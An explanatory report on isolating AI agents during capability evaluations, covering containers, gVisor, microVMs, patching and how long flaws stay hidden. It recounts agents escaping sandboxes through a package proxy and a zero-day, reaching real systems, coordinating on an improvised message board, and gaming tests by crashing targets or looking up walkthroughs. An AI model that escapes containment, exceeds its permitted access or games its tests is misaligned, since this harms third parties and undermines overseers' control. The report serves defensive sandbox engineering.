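# Securing the sandboxes used to evaluate capable AI agents: isolation, patching and layered defences

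## What an evaluation sandbox is and why it must hold

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI model can run commands while researchers test its abilities. An AI agent needs one because it acts over many steps with tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or a package installer, and a computer carries out its instructions. A model that only answers exam questions can be tested without a sandbox, since its output is text for a person or a program to read. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a repeated feedback loop to solve complex problems, such as debugging software or finding security holes.

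Security tests strain isolation the most, because the agent has both the tools and the assignment to break into something, and the sandbox has to confine it to targets built for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls around them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

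### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for the institute's open-source testing software Inspect, contains a small example of an evaluation. The task is to answer whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt". The test's author stored the correct answer, "Yes", beforehand.

The harness is the software outside the sandbox that passes the model's commands in and the results back. It first starts a container and copies the file into it. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, called the host. The harness then sends the model the question and a description of the one tool available, which lists the contents of a directory.

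The model only receives and produces text, and never acts on the container directly. Its first reply is a request to use the tool. The harness runs the tool's code, which executes an ordinary listing command in the container. The container returns a line with the file's name, which the harness passes to the model, and the model answers the question. A scorer, a short piece of code that belongs to the test, checks whether the answer includes the word "Yes" and records the result. Inspect then removes the container.

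A security evaluation has the same parts but a longer loop. AISI's guide to Inspect gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent explores a system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Here the tool is a full shell, so the model can request any command. It reasons about what to try, runs a command, reads the output and repeats, for many hours in the hardest current tests. The scorer looks for the flag in the model's answer.

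### Where the boundaries lie

Even with a sandbox switched on, the tools, the agent's program and the scorer remain part of the harness and run in the main evaluation process, according to AISI. Only the work they request through the sandbox interface happens in the container. The harness therefore handles output that the agent controls. By default, Inspect limits a command's output to 10 megabytes and a file read to 100 megabytes, so that a runaway command does not exhaust memory or hang the evaluation. These limits do little against an agent that writes output meant to make the harness misbehave. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* lists such injection attacks on the harness as a possible future risk.

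The strength of the boundary between a sandbox and its host depends on what the two share. Processes in a container use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other sandbox on it. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. With either, a flaw in the sandbox's kernel is not enough by itself to give control of the host, though the software that simulates the computer can also have flaws.

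The remaining boundary separates the sandbox from the network. Engineers can block traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, or restrict it to an allowlist of permitted destinations. Many tasks require extra software, so an organisation can run a package proxy, an internal service that fetches and stores packages so that the sandbox need not contact the internet. The weak point of such arrangements is transitive access, which means using a permitted service to reach systems that the sandbox cannot contact directly. In July 2026, a package proxy became the way out of an OpenAI environment that had no direct internet connection.

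A sandbox's isolation depends on its settings as much as its design. The configuration that Inspect generates for a container cuts off its network access. If a test author supplies a custom configuration, it replaces the generated one. Unless the author repeats the network setting, the container uses the default of Docker, the underlying container software, which allows outbound internet access. Even a correct setting restricts only processes inside the container, so a web-search tool, which runs outside it, can still reach the internet.

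### Flaws, fixes and layers

All of these boundaries consist of software and settings. The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and settings that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The attack surface is all the code and settings that an agent can interact with from inside the sandbox. A package proxy is part of both, even though its purpose is to deliver software rather than to confine the agent.

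A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor does not know about, so no fix exists. Once a flaw is disclosed, it usually receives a public identifier called a CVE (common vulnerabilities and exposures). A patch is the vendor's corrected software. Until an operator installs it, the system has a known unpatched flaw, which can be more dangerous than a zero-day because the description is public and an agent with internet access can look it up. Patch latency is the time between discovering a flaw and installing its fix on the system at risk. During that time an operator can apply a mitigation, which blocks use of the flaw without repairing it, for example by disabling the affected function.

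Patches and mitigations deal with known flaws, while two older principles, least privilege and defence in depth, limit the harm from undiscovered ones. Least privilege means giving each workload only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that must install packages needs to read from the package store but not write to it. Defence in depth means placing several independent protections one behind the other, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system. Protections that share a dependency can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if a container and the firewall that guards it both depend on the host's kernel, one kernel flaw can defeat both.

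### Why developers test without safeguards

Commercial models are trained to refuse certain requests, and classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges. Developers remove these protections to measure a model's maximum capability. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the July incident that it estimates maximal cyber capability by running the evaluation without the classifiers it uses in its products.

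A test with safeguards on largely measures the safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with attempts to talk it past its refusals, and the model refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests; the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A capability test with refusals in place could rank the stronger model below the weaker one. It would also fail to show what a person could do after getting around the refusals, which a developer needs to know before deciding how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI's internal rules define their strictest cyber level, "Critical", by ability alone. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

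The environment then has to prevent much of the misbehaviour that the model's own restraints would prevent elsewhere. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, models running with the harness and standing instructions of Codex, the company's coding product, did so less than one percent as often as models running with the sparse instructions common in research.

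That result also raises an objection to the practice, because an evaluator could remove a model's refusal to attack anything and still instruct it to stay within the task. Figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised security work, give this idea some support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in 100% with them. Evaluators should probably give such instructions routinely, but they cannot rely on them. A rate of 0.07% still means seven cases in ten thousand runs, and models increasingly recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the safety documentation of OpenAI's November 2026 models, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations. A model that leaves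 a decoy alone may not do the same with a service it takes for real.

### The agent to plan for

A threat model describes what the adversary can do and is likely to try. For an evaluation sandbox, it need not assume malice. OpenAI judged that its models in July were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark, and they went to extreme lengths to find one.

An agent may look for shortcuts, especially when the intended route is blocked. CAISI searched its old test records and found that models had looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises online, or crashed a target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman report that on one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success that came from such a crash. These shortcuts made scores unreliable but harmed nobody outside the tests. Agents go further when a task is impossible. ExploitGym, the benchmark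 in the July incident, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in the package proxy.

An agent may also work for days. OpenAI found that participation in the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning it allowed a model. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, since an agent with no solution in reach also has the most reason to keep working. Either way, defenders can no longer rely on tedium to protect a gap that takes hundreds of attempts to find.

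Evaluators run many copies of an agent at once. Inspect gives each task its own sandbox so that runs do not disturb one another, but the sandboxes are no longer fully separate if they can all write to the same service. In OpenAI's case, agents on unrelated tasks left notes for one another on such a service, so what one had learned became available to the rest. The risk that matters to the defender is that any one of the copies finds a gap.

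Finally, an agent may find flaws that nobody has reported. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the newest measurement, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy that has strong security controls. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has no deliberately planted route to compromise. The agents received a goal and control of the network's research section, but no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

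AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because, safeguards aside, it expects the models to be capable of more than it saw. Several conditions nevertheless made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that there were no human or AI defenders, that AISI had switched off a Windows protection for technical reasons, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly. The router matters to anyone who builds sandboxes because it gave the models more access than intended, even though AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its architecture.

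Zero Energy imitates a company network, not a sandbox. OpenAI's controlled security tests with GPT-6 Cyber and other models provide more direct evidence about sandboxes. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that agents in these tests combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, covers tests on real software and hardware. It reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Defenders can therefore still expect some barriers to stop current models, but they have no reliable way to tell in advance which ones.

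### Three kinds of failure

The most obvious risk is accidental damage. An agent can delete files that others need, fill a disk or overload a service while doing what it was asked to do. AISI named this as its main concern at the time it released its sandboxing toolkit, although it was already running tests of deliberate escape. Limits on processor time and memory, and containers that the harness discards after each task, confine most of the damage.

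An agent escapes the sandbox when it reaches the host, or a network destination that a boundary should have blocked. It can do this only if there is a flaw or a wrong setting, and the remedy is stronger isolation.

An agent can act out of scope through access it was granted, without breaking its isolation. In the evaluation behind its August report, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and it reports that in a small number of runs they used that access to act against real systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. A better virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the evaluators had allowed the agents to reach the internet. The relevant protections are narrower access and monitoring of how the agent uses it.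 The July incident at OpenAI combined all three failures: agents wrote to the package proxy with credentials they had been given, their traffic took it out of service for a time, and they later reached the internet through a zero-day in the same software.

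## Why isolated environments still contain unknown flaws

An evaluation environment contains unknown flaws because it consists of many large programs, and no existing method can show that all of them are free of errors. The environment that failed at OpenAI in July 2026 had many such parts. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container inside a virtual machine and controlled the network boundary separately. An internal package service supplied software, and some workloads could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. The rules differed between workloads.

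### What must work for a sandbox to hold

A typical environment relies on eight components.

| Component | What it does | How an agent's actions reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Run every instruction and keep the memory of different programs apart | Directly, since the agent's programs run on the processor |
| Kernel or hypervisor | The kernel separates processes; the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates those machines | Directly, through requests for files, memory and devices |
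| Container runtime | Creates each container and sets its limits | When the harness starts a container or runs a command in it |
| Orchestrator | Assigns sandboxes to machines, starts them and removes them | Only if the sandbox can contact its control interface |
| Harness | Passes commands in and results back | Through the output of the agent's commands |
| Package proxy | Fetches and stores software | Over the network, by design |
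| Identity service | Issues credentials and decides what each one permits | Through any credential in the sandbox |
| Configuration | Sets what the other components allow | Through whatever a wrong setting leaves open |

All eight belong to the trusted computing base if the aim is to keep an agent off both the host and the internet. A narrower aim depends on fewer of them. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only through flaws in the package service, which had its own route to the internet.

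The attack surface is the part of the environment that the agent can send input to. It only partly overlaps with the trusted computing base, which is the part that isolation depends on. A text editor inside the container is in the attack surface, but a flaw in it gives the agent no new access because isolation does not depend on the editor. The firmware that starts the host is in the trusted computing base, but an agent normally has no way to send it input. The most dangerous code, such as the kernel, is in both groups. Engineers can shrink this overlap without repairing anything, for example by cutting the network route from sandboxes to the orchestrator or by switching off kernel functions that no task needs.

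The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026). *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of software, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. At the reviewed rate, 40 million lines would contain between 1,200 and 80,000 bugs. Most bugs don't affect security, and any one machine runs only part of the kernel, but an agent needs only one usable flaw in the right place.

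### What testing and proof can establish

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Testing can reveal a flaw, but it can rule flaws out only if it covers every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years. Real components also keep state from earlier inputs, handle several requests at once and depend on one another's settings, so two components that each pass their tests can be unsafe together.

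Fuzzing speeds up the search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) looked for the effect of fuzzing on the Linux kernel. They expected the average age of newly fixed memory flaws, the kind fuzzing is well suited to find, to rise at first as old flaws surfaced and then to fall. They found no such pattern in data up to 2020, and memory flaws followed the same trend as all others.

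Experience with the kernel's USB code suggests that flaws remain because each testing tool misses some code. One researcher reported a batch of flaws there in 2017 and another in 2019, when he resumed the work. Another team then built a different fuzzer, which reached code that earlier tools had missed and found more flaws in kernel versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. CVE counts probably understate the benefit of fuzzing, since developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller alone, and most of these never received a CVE.

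Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program. It is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the program's code satisfies a precise specification. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a small kernel (or microkernel) that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. If the proof's assumptions hold, whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, cannot occur in that code. Later proofs showed that seL4 isolates programs from each other when their access rights are set up correctly.

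The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. The proofs of separation do not cover timing leaks, in which one program infers another's data from how long the shared processor takes to respond. They also depend on access rights being set correctly, so if an engineer gives a sandbox a network connection by mistake, a verified kernel will still provide it. A verified kernel does not fix the software that runs on it, so a package proxy would have the same flaws on seL4 as on Linux. An evaluator could still gain a good deal from a verified kernel, because the kernel is so directly exposed to the agent. But Linux is over 4,000 times the size of the code that Klein and colleagues verified, and nobody has produced such a proof for a kernel of that size.

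### How long flaws stay hidden

Some of the best data on undiscovered flaws come from people who search for them professionally and keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained records covering 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a research group they code-named BUSBY. Governments used many of the group's products. Three analysts established when BUSBY had found each flaw, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists to see whether an outsider had since disclosed it.

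The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaw. This is an estimate because more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted a long life, though they had complete dates for only 127 exploits and might have missed a weak effect. Rediscovery, the share of a secret stock of flaws that outsiders find and disclose, was about 5.7% in a typical year, but 40% when they treated the whole 14 years as one period.

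Others in the trade dispute the estimate of how long exploits last. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who had seen an average lifetime closer to one year and a maximum of three. BUSBY's own records show that lifetimes vary by source, with exploits the group had bought from others lasting only 1.4 years on average. The rediscovery rate probably understates how often others know of a flaw, because Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public.

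Open-source archives record every change to the code, so researchers can estimate the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this for 5,914 CVEs in 11 projects. In the Linux kernel, the average was 1,733 days (4.7 years) and the median was 1,364 days. RAND's 6.9 years cannot be compared directly with these figures, because RAND started counting when BUSBY found each flaw, some time after it had entered the code.

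The reported average lifetime of a kernel flaw depends on what counts as a flaw. *A Deeper Look at 125,000 Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Qu, 2026) reports 2.1 years, but it counts bug fixes in general, not only those with a CVE. For 9,876 of the most recent fixes, the first part of Qu's analysis, on Pebblebed's site, gives an average of 2.8 years, a median of one year and a maximum of 20.7 years. The dates are approximate because, as Przymus and colleagues warn, reorganised code and missing early history can hide the change that introduced a flaw. The archives also omit flaws that nobody has found yet, so they cannot give the average lifetime of all flaws.

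Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of flaws closely follow an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw that has survived for five years is no more likely to be found in the next year than a new one. At the average lifetime for Linux flaws, that chance is about 19% a year. Years of service without a reported flaw are therefore weak evidence that a component has none.

### What changed when models began to search

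All of these lifetimes reflect searches by people and conventional tools. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) described to a committee of the US Congress how AI systems joined the search. In summer 2024, an agent found and patched one flaw in the database software SQLite. In spring 2025, researchers in Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of the time, and that summer Google reported about 20 from its own agent. Meserole, who heads an association funded by the large AI developers, argued that the abilities of 2026 continued this trend and should have surprised nobody. The counts show growth, but they can't be used to measure its rate because they come from different software and different amounts of effort.

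*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, an AI model found a previously unknown flaw in the browser Firefox. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic first asked the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce known flaws in old versions. It did well, but its training data might have contained the answers, so they gave it the current version, where any flaw it found would be new. After twenty minutes it reported a memory flaw in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. One researcher confirmed the flaw in a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team reported it to Mozilla, the browser's maker, with a proposed fix. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

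Human checking had become the slow step. After the team shared a few more confirmed flaws, Mozilla's engineers asked for all the findings in bulk, including those whose effect on security was uncertain. In two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of the flaws as high severity, equivalent to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

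Most of the other 90 or so reports identified real bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes them as crashes and logic errors without security consequences. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, earlier AI-written reports had burdened open-source projects with false positives, but Anthropic's differed because they included small test cases that let engineers reproduce each problem quickly. Neither organisation's account gives the number of candidates Anthropic's researchers discarded before filing, so the model's false-positive rate without human help remains unknown.

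For anyone who relies on tested software, the more important result is that decades of fuzzing, automated code analysis and expert review had left flaws in Firefox. Some of the minor findings were similar to what fuzzers usually catch, but Mozilla also reports classes of logic errors that its fuzzers had never uncovered. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) adds that its own staff then found dozens more vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues report more than 500 zero-days that Claude found in other well-tested open-source programs, and further flaws in the Linux kernel.

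Finding a flaw was still much easier than using it. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the Firefox flaws into working attacks, and succeeded in two cases. Both attacks worked only in a test version without some of the browser's defences, including its own sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues doubted that this gap would last long, and by July OpenAI's agents were exploiting flaws they had found themselves.

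### Ten components with a 5% chance each

An environment with many components can have a substantial chance of being exploitable even when the chance for each component is low. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can reach ten components, and that a determined search has an independent 5% chance of finding an exploitable flaw in each. The chance that the search finds no flaws is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that it finds at least one is about 40%.

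If the engineers cut the reachable components from ten to five, the chance falls to 23%. If they keep all ten but halve the odds for each, it falls to 22%. Removing half the components from the agent's reach therefore helps about as much as making every component twice as secure.

This arithmetic assumes that the components are independent, but in practice they are not. If each still has a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one of the ten has a flaw could be anywhere from 5%, if either all of them share the same flaw or none has one, to 50%, if no two ever have a flaw at the same time. Shared code lowers the chance that any component fails but makes it more likely that several fail from the same cause. The Heartbleed flaw could cause such a failure because it was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that millions of websites used.

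Discoveries can also depend on one another. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) recounts that Heartbleed went unnoticed for three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that a new tool, or new attention to one area of code, can cause such bursts. A new model may cause one in every component at once. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equally likely cases, a weak searcher with a 1% chance per component and a strong one with 9%. The overall chance of at least one flaw drops slightly, to 35%, but against the strong searcher it is 61%. An evaluator testing a new model does not know beforehand which case applies.

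The calculation also counts every flaw as an escape. Some flaws only let the agent reach the next barrier, so 40% is the chance that at least one barrier fails, not the chance that the agent escapes.

### Exhausting the stock or outpacing repair

AI searches could make this software safer by reducing the number of flaws left to find. Mozilla compares the present with the early days of fuzzing and expects a "substantial backlog" of newly discoverable bugs, but that backlog can run out. Developers can search their own code before they release it, and Ben Asher and colleagues estimated that finding a flaw cost a tenth as much as exploiting it. Separate researchers may also find the same flaw more often. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the rate of rediscovery was low partly because private and public researchers used different techniques. If both now use similar models, a vendor is more likely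 to find the flaw that an attacker would have found.

Searches could instead find flaws faster than people can repair them. Ben Asher and colleagues concede that maintainers of open-source software are already "underwater". According to SC Media, Anthropic's disclosure policy includes human review and rules out sending large batches of reports to a project that has not agreed to them. These limits protect maintainers but can leave known flaws waiting in a queue.

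Older data give this pessimistic reading some support. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws when they were repaired rose by about 43 days per year. They thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that developers were running out of new flaws and working through the old ones. In the second case, the distribution of ages should have changed shape, and it did not. More hopefully, in some projects, such as the browser Chromium, the age of flawed code was growing more slowly than the age of the code as a whole, which may mean that the oldest parts were maturing.

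Searches of Firefox with AI in early 2026 suggest that large programs contain many more flaws than anyone has removed. After Anthropic's reports had led to 22 CVEs, Mozilla's own staff found dozens more vulnerabilities. They would not have found so many if few had remained, though a later search could still find few.

Sandbox builders are worse placed than Mozilla in two ways. Their harnesses and configurations are often specific to one organisation, so outside researchers do not examine them. The model under test may also be stronger than any available to software vendors. The model that drove most of the July incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the makers of the software around it had no chance to use it first to search their own products for flaws.

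## Separating the agent's code from the host machine

Any large component may contain an undiscovered flaw. Engineers therefore judge an isolation design by which components the agent's code can reach, and by how many of them must fail before the agent controls the host. The designs differ mainly in what handles system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel for files, memory or network connections. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles them. Stronger designs put a second kernel or a simulated computer between the agent's code and the host's kernel, or give the agent a machine with nothing else on it.

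### Ordinary containers

Docker and similar tools build a container from features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces hide other processes, users and network connections from a group of processes. Control groups cap the processor time and memory the group can use. A filter rejects system calls that are not on an approved list. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes Amazon's microVM software, calls the filter the most important of these protections, because programs in a container make their calls directly to the host's kernel.

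Each call that the filter blocks removes some kernel code from the agent's reach but may break a program that needs the call. Agache and colleagues cite measurements in which a trivial Linux program used 15 different calls and a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needed 224. An agent that may install any software needs close to the full list. Agache and colleagues also cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. Blocking only the rare calls can therefore remove a good deal of risk, as long as no task needs them.

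An agent can take over the host through a flaw in the kernel code it can still reach, or through a configuration mistake alone. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models in containers with known weaknesses built in. Configuration mistakes were the weak point from the start, and one later model escaped every container at least once. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, each container in this benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, ran inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escaped still could not reach real systems.

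A correctly configured and fully patched container is a much harder target, but its safety still depends on a single kernel. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and privileges the workload does not need.

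Containers remain popular because they add so little overhead. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) compared the main isolation designs on one server. A Docker container started in about 100 milliseconds. Starting it through Docker's usual background service added about 250 milliseconds. The container read from disk as fast as the bare machine and lost about 10% of network speed.

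### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program without special privileges. It intercepts each system call from the container and does the work itself, using only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. A separate program, the Gofer, handles files.

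An agent that takes over gVisor's Sentry is still confined by a system-call filter and namespaces. To control the host, it needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the filter still lets it reach. This is safer than a plain container, but the host's kernel is still the last barrier. For this reason, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below designs that give each container a full virtual machine.

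The Sentry reimplements the Linux interface but lacks some system calls, so gVisor runs fewer programs than Docker. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter kind of sandbox, mentions particular difficulty with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. In an evaluation, a tool that fails to run can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

In van Rijn and Rellermeyer's tests, gVisor started in about 190 milliseconds. Its disk speed was at best half that of most other designs, and its slower network responses took three to four times as long. The penalties look smaller in *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in health care. In that deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for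 each reply from the model, so these delays made no practical difference. Agents in an evaluation also spend much of their time waiting for the model, but compiling a large program would be noticeably slower.

### MicroVMs: Firecracker and Kata Containers

A microVM gives the agent its own Linux kernel. The agent can use every feature of that kernel, or even take full control of it, without gaining access to the host. Two pieces of host software, KVM and the monitor, confine the agent. KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel and uses special processor features to run the microVM's instructions while keeping its memory separate. The monitor is a program that simulates the microVM's disk, network card and other devices.

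Amazon built Firecracker for cloud services that run code from many customers on the same machines. Its engineers tried to make the monitor as small as possible. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and simulates only a handful of devices, while QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines and supports more than 40 devices. The engineers also gave the microVM a raw disk instead of shared folders, because sharing folders would expose the host's large and complex file-system code to the untrusted program.

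To reach the host, an agent must exploit a flaw in the monitor or in KVM. A flaw in the monitor is not enough by itself, because a further layer, the jailer, confines the monitor to its own directory and namespaces and to 24 system calls. A flaw in KVM would be more serious because KVM is part of the host's kernel, so the jailer gives no protection against such a flaw.

Kata Containers runs each container inside its own virtual machine, and operators can keep using their usual container commands. It can use QEMU or Firecracker as its virtual machine monitor. In the version that van Rijn and Rellermeyer tested, the host shared the container's files with the virtual machine. This is more convenient than Firecracker's raw disk but exposes more code.

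Commercial services that run agents' code mostly use microVMs. According to *SideKernel* (2026), the hosted sandboxes of E2B and Vercel use Firecracker microVMs, as do two of Amazon's cloud services. *Tracekit Box* (2026) also uses Firecracker, because it starts fast enough for every job to have its own virtual machine and lets the host decide exactly which communication channels that machine has.

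### What a microVM costs

Published start-up times for Firecracker range from about 125 milliseconds to more than two seconds, mainly because researchers stopped timing at different points. Agache and colleagues reported less than 125 milliseconds, but they measured only until the microVM's kernel started its first program, and they used a stripped-down kernel. Using Ubuntu's standard kernel instead added 900 milliseconds. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer considered this method unfair to other systems. They timed the whole process from start to exit and got about 350 milliseconds.

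An evaluator must also wait for the container inside the microVM to be ready. On that measure, *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 1.9 for Kata, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker. The paper presents Edera, a rival system, so its authors had an interest in the comparison. However, an older measurement in *SEUSS* (2019) is similar, at over three seconds for a small web program in Kata with Firecracker. Two to three seconds is therefore a sensible planning figure.

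Memory figures also depend on what researchers include. Agache and colleagues found that each Firecracker monitor used about 3 megabytes and each QEMU monitor about 131, but these figures leave out the memory that the additional kernel uses inside the virtual machine. *SEUSS* measured the full increase for Kata with Firecracker at more than 100 megabytes per instance.

A running microVM computes about as fast as the bare machine, but its disk and network traffic are slower. In Amazon's tests, Firecracker handled about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, and its network connection carried about 15 gigabits per second, compared with the host's 44. These results are from 2020, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve them. Most agent tasks would stay well below both limits, though the disk could slow a task that searches a large code base.

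### Whether a microVM exposes less of the host

van Rijn and Rellermeyer also found something that seems to contradict the case for stronger isolation. They recorded which functions of the host's kernel ran while each design performed the same kinds of work, and gave more weight to functions that attackers were more likely to exploit. Firecracker used more of the host's kernel than any other design, and gVisor and Kata used more than plain containers did. If a wider interface means more places for a flaw, then these designs look weaker than Docker.

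Agache and colleagues cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which virtualisation led to fewer calls to host functions. More importantly, such counts measure what ordinary programs do, not what a hostile program could do. An agent in a container can make any system call the filter allows, including rare ones that no benchmark uses, whereas an agent in a microVM can influence the host's kernel only through KVM and a few simulated devices. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer acknowledge that their measure does not capture the value of layering several barriers. Their finding is still a useful warning that a microVM relies heavily on the host's kernel, which needs patching just as urgently.

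Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers had almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark. The ranking of designs therefore depends more on reasoning about their structure than on direct security tests. The structural argument for choosing microVMs over containers is still strong, because exploiting a flaw in a microVM's own kernel gives the agent control only of the virtual machine it was already free to use.

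### Full virtual machines and dedicated machines

A full virtual machine can run almost any operating system and simulate much more hardware than a microVM. Evaluators need one for tasks that involve Windows, for example, because Firecracker could not start Windows without significant changes. As in a microVM, the agent's code has its own kernel, and the host is exposed if KVM or the monitor fails.

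A full virtual machine is not necessarily more secure than a microVM, because both use the same processor features and the full machine's larger monitor gives an agent more code to attack. However, a full virtual machine can imitate a realistic target without weakening the boundary around it. Its startup time depends on what the operator installs. With a minimal system, QEMU started faster than Firecracker in van Rijn and Rellermeyer's tests but slower in Amazon's. A complete operating system typically takes seconds to start. QEMU nearly matched the physical disk's speed on large reads and writes, but lost about a quarter of network speed.

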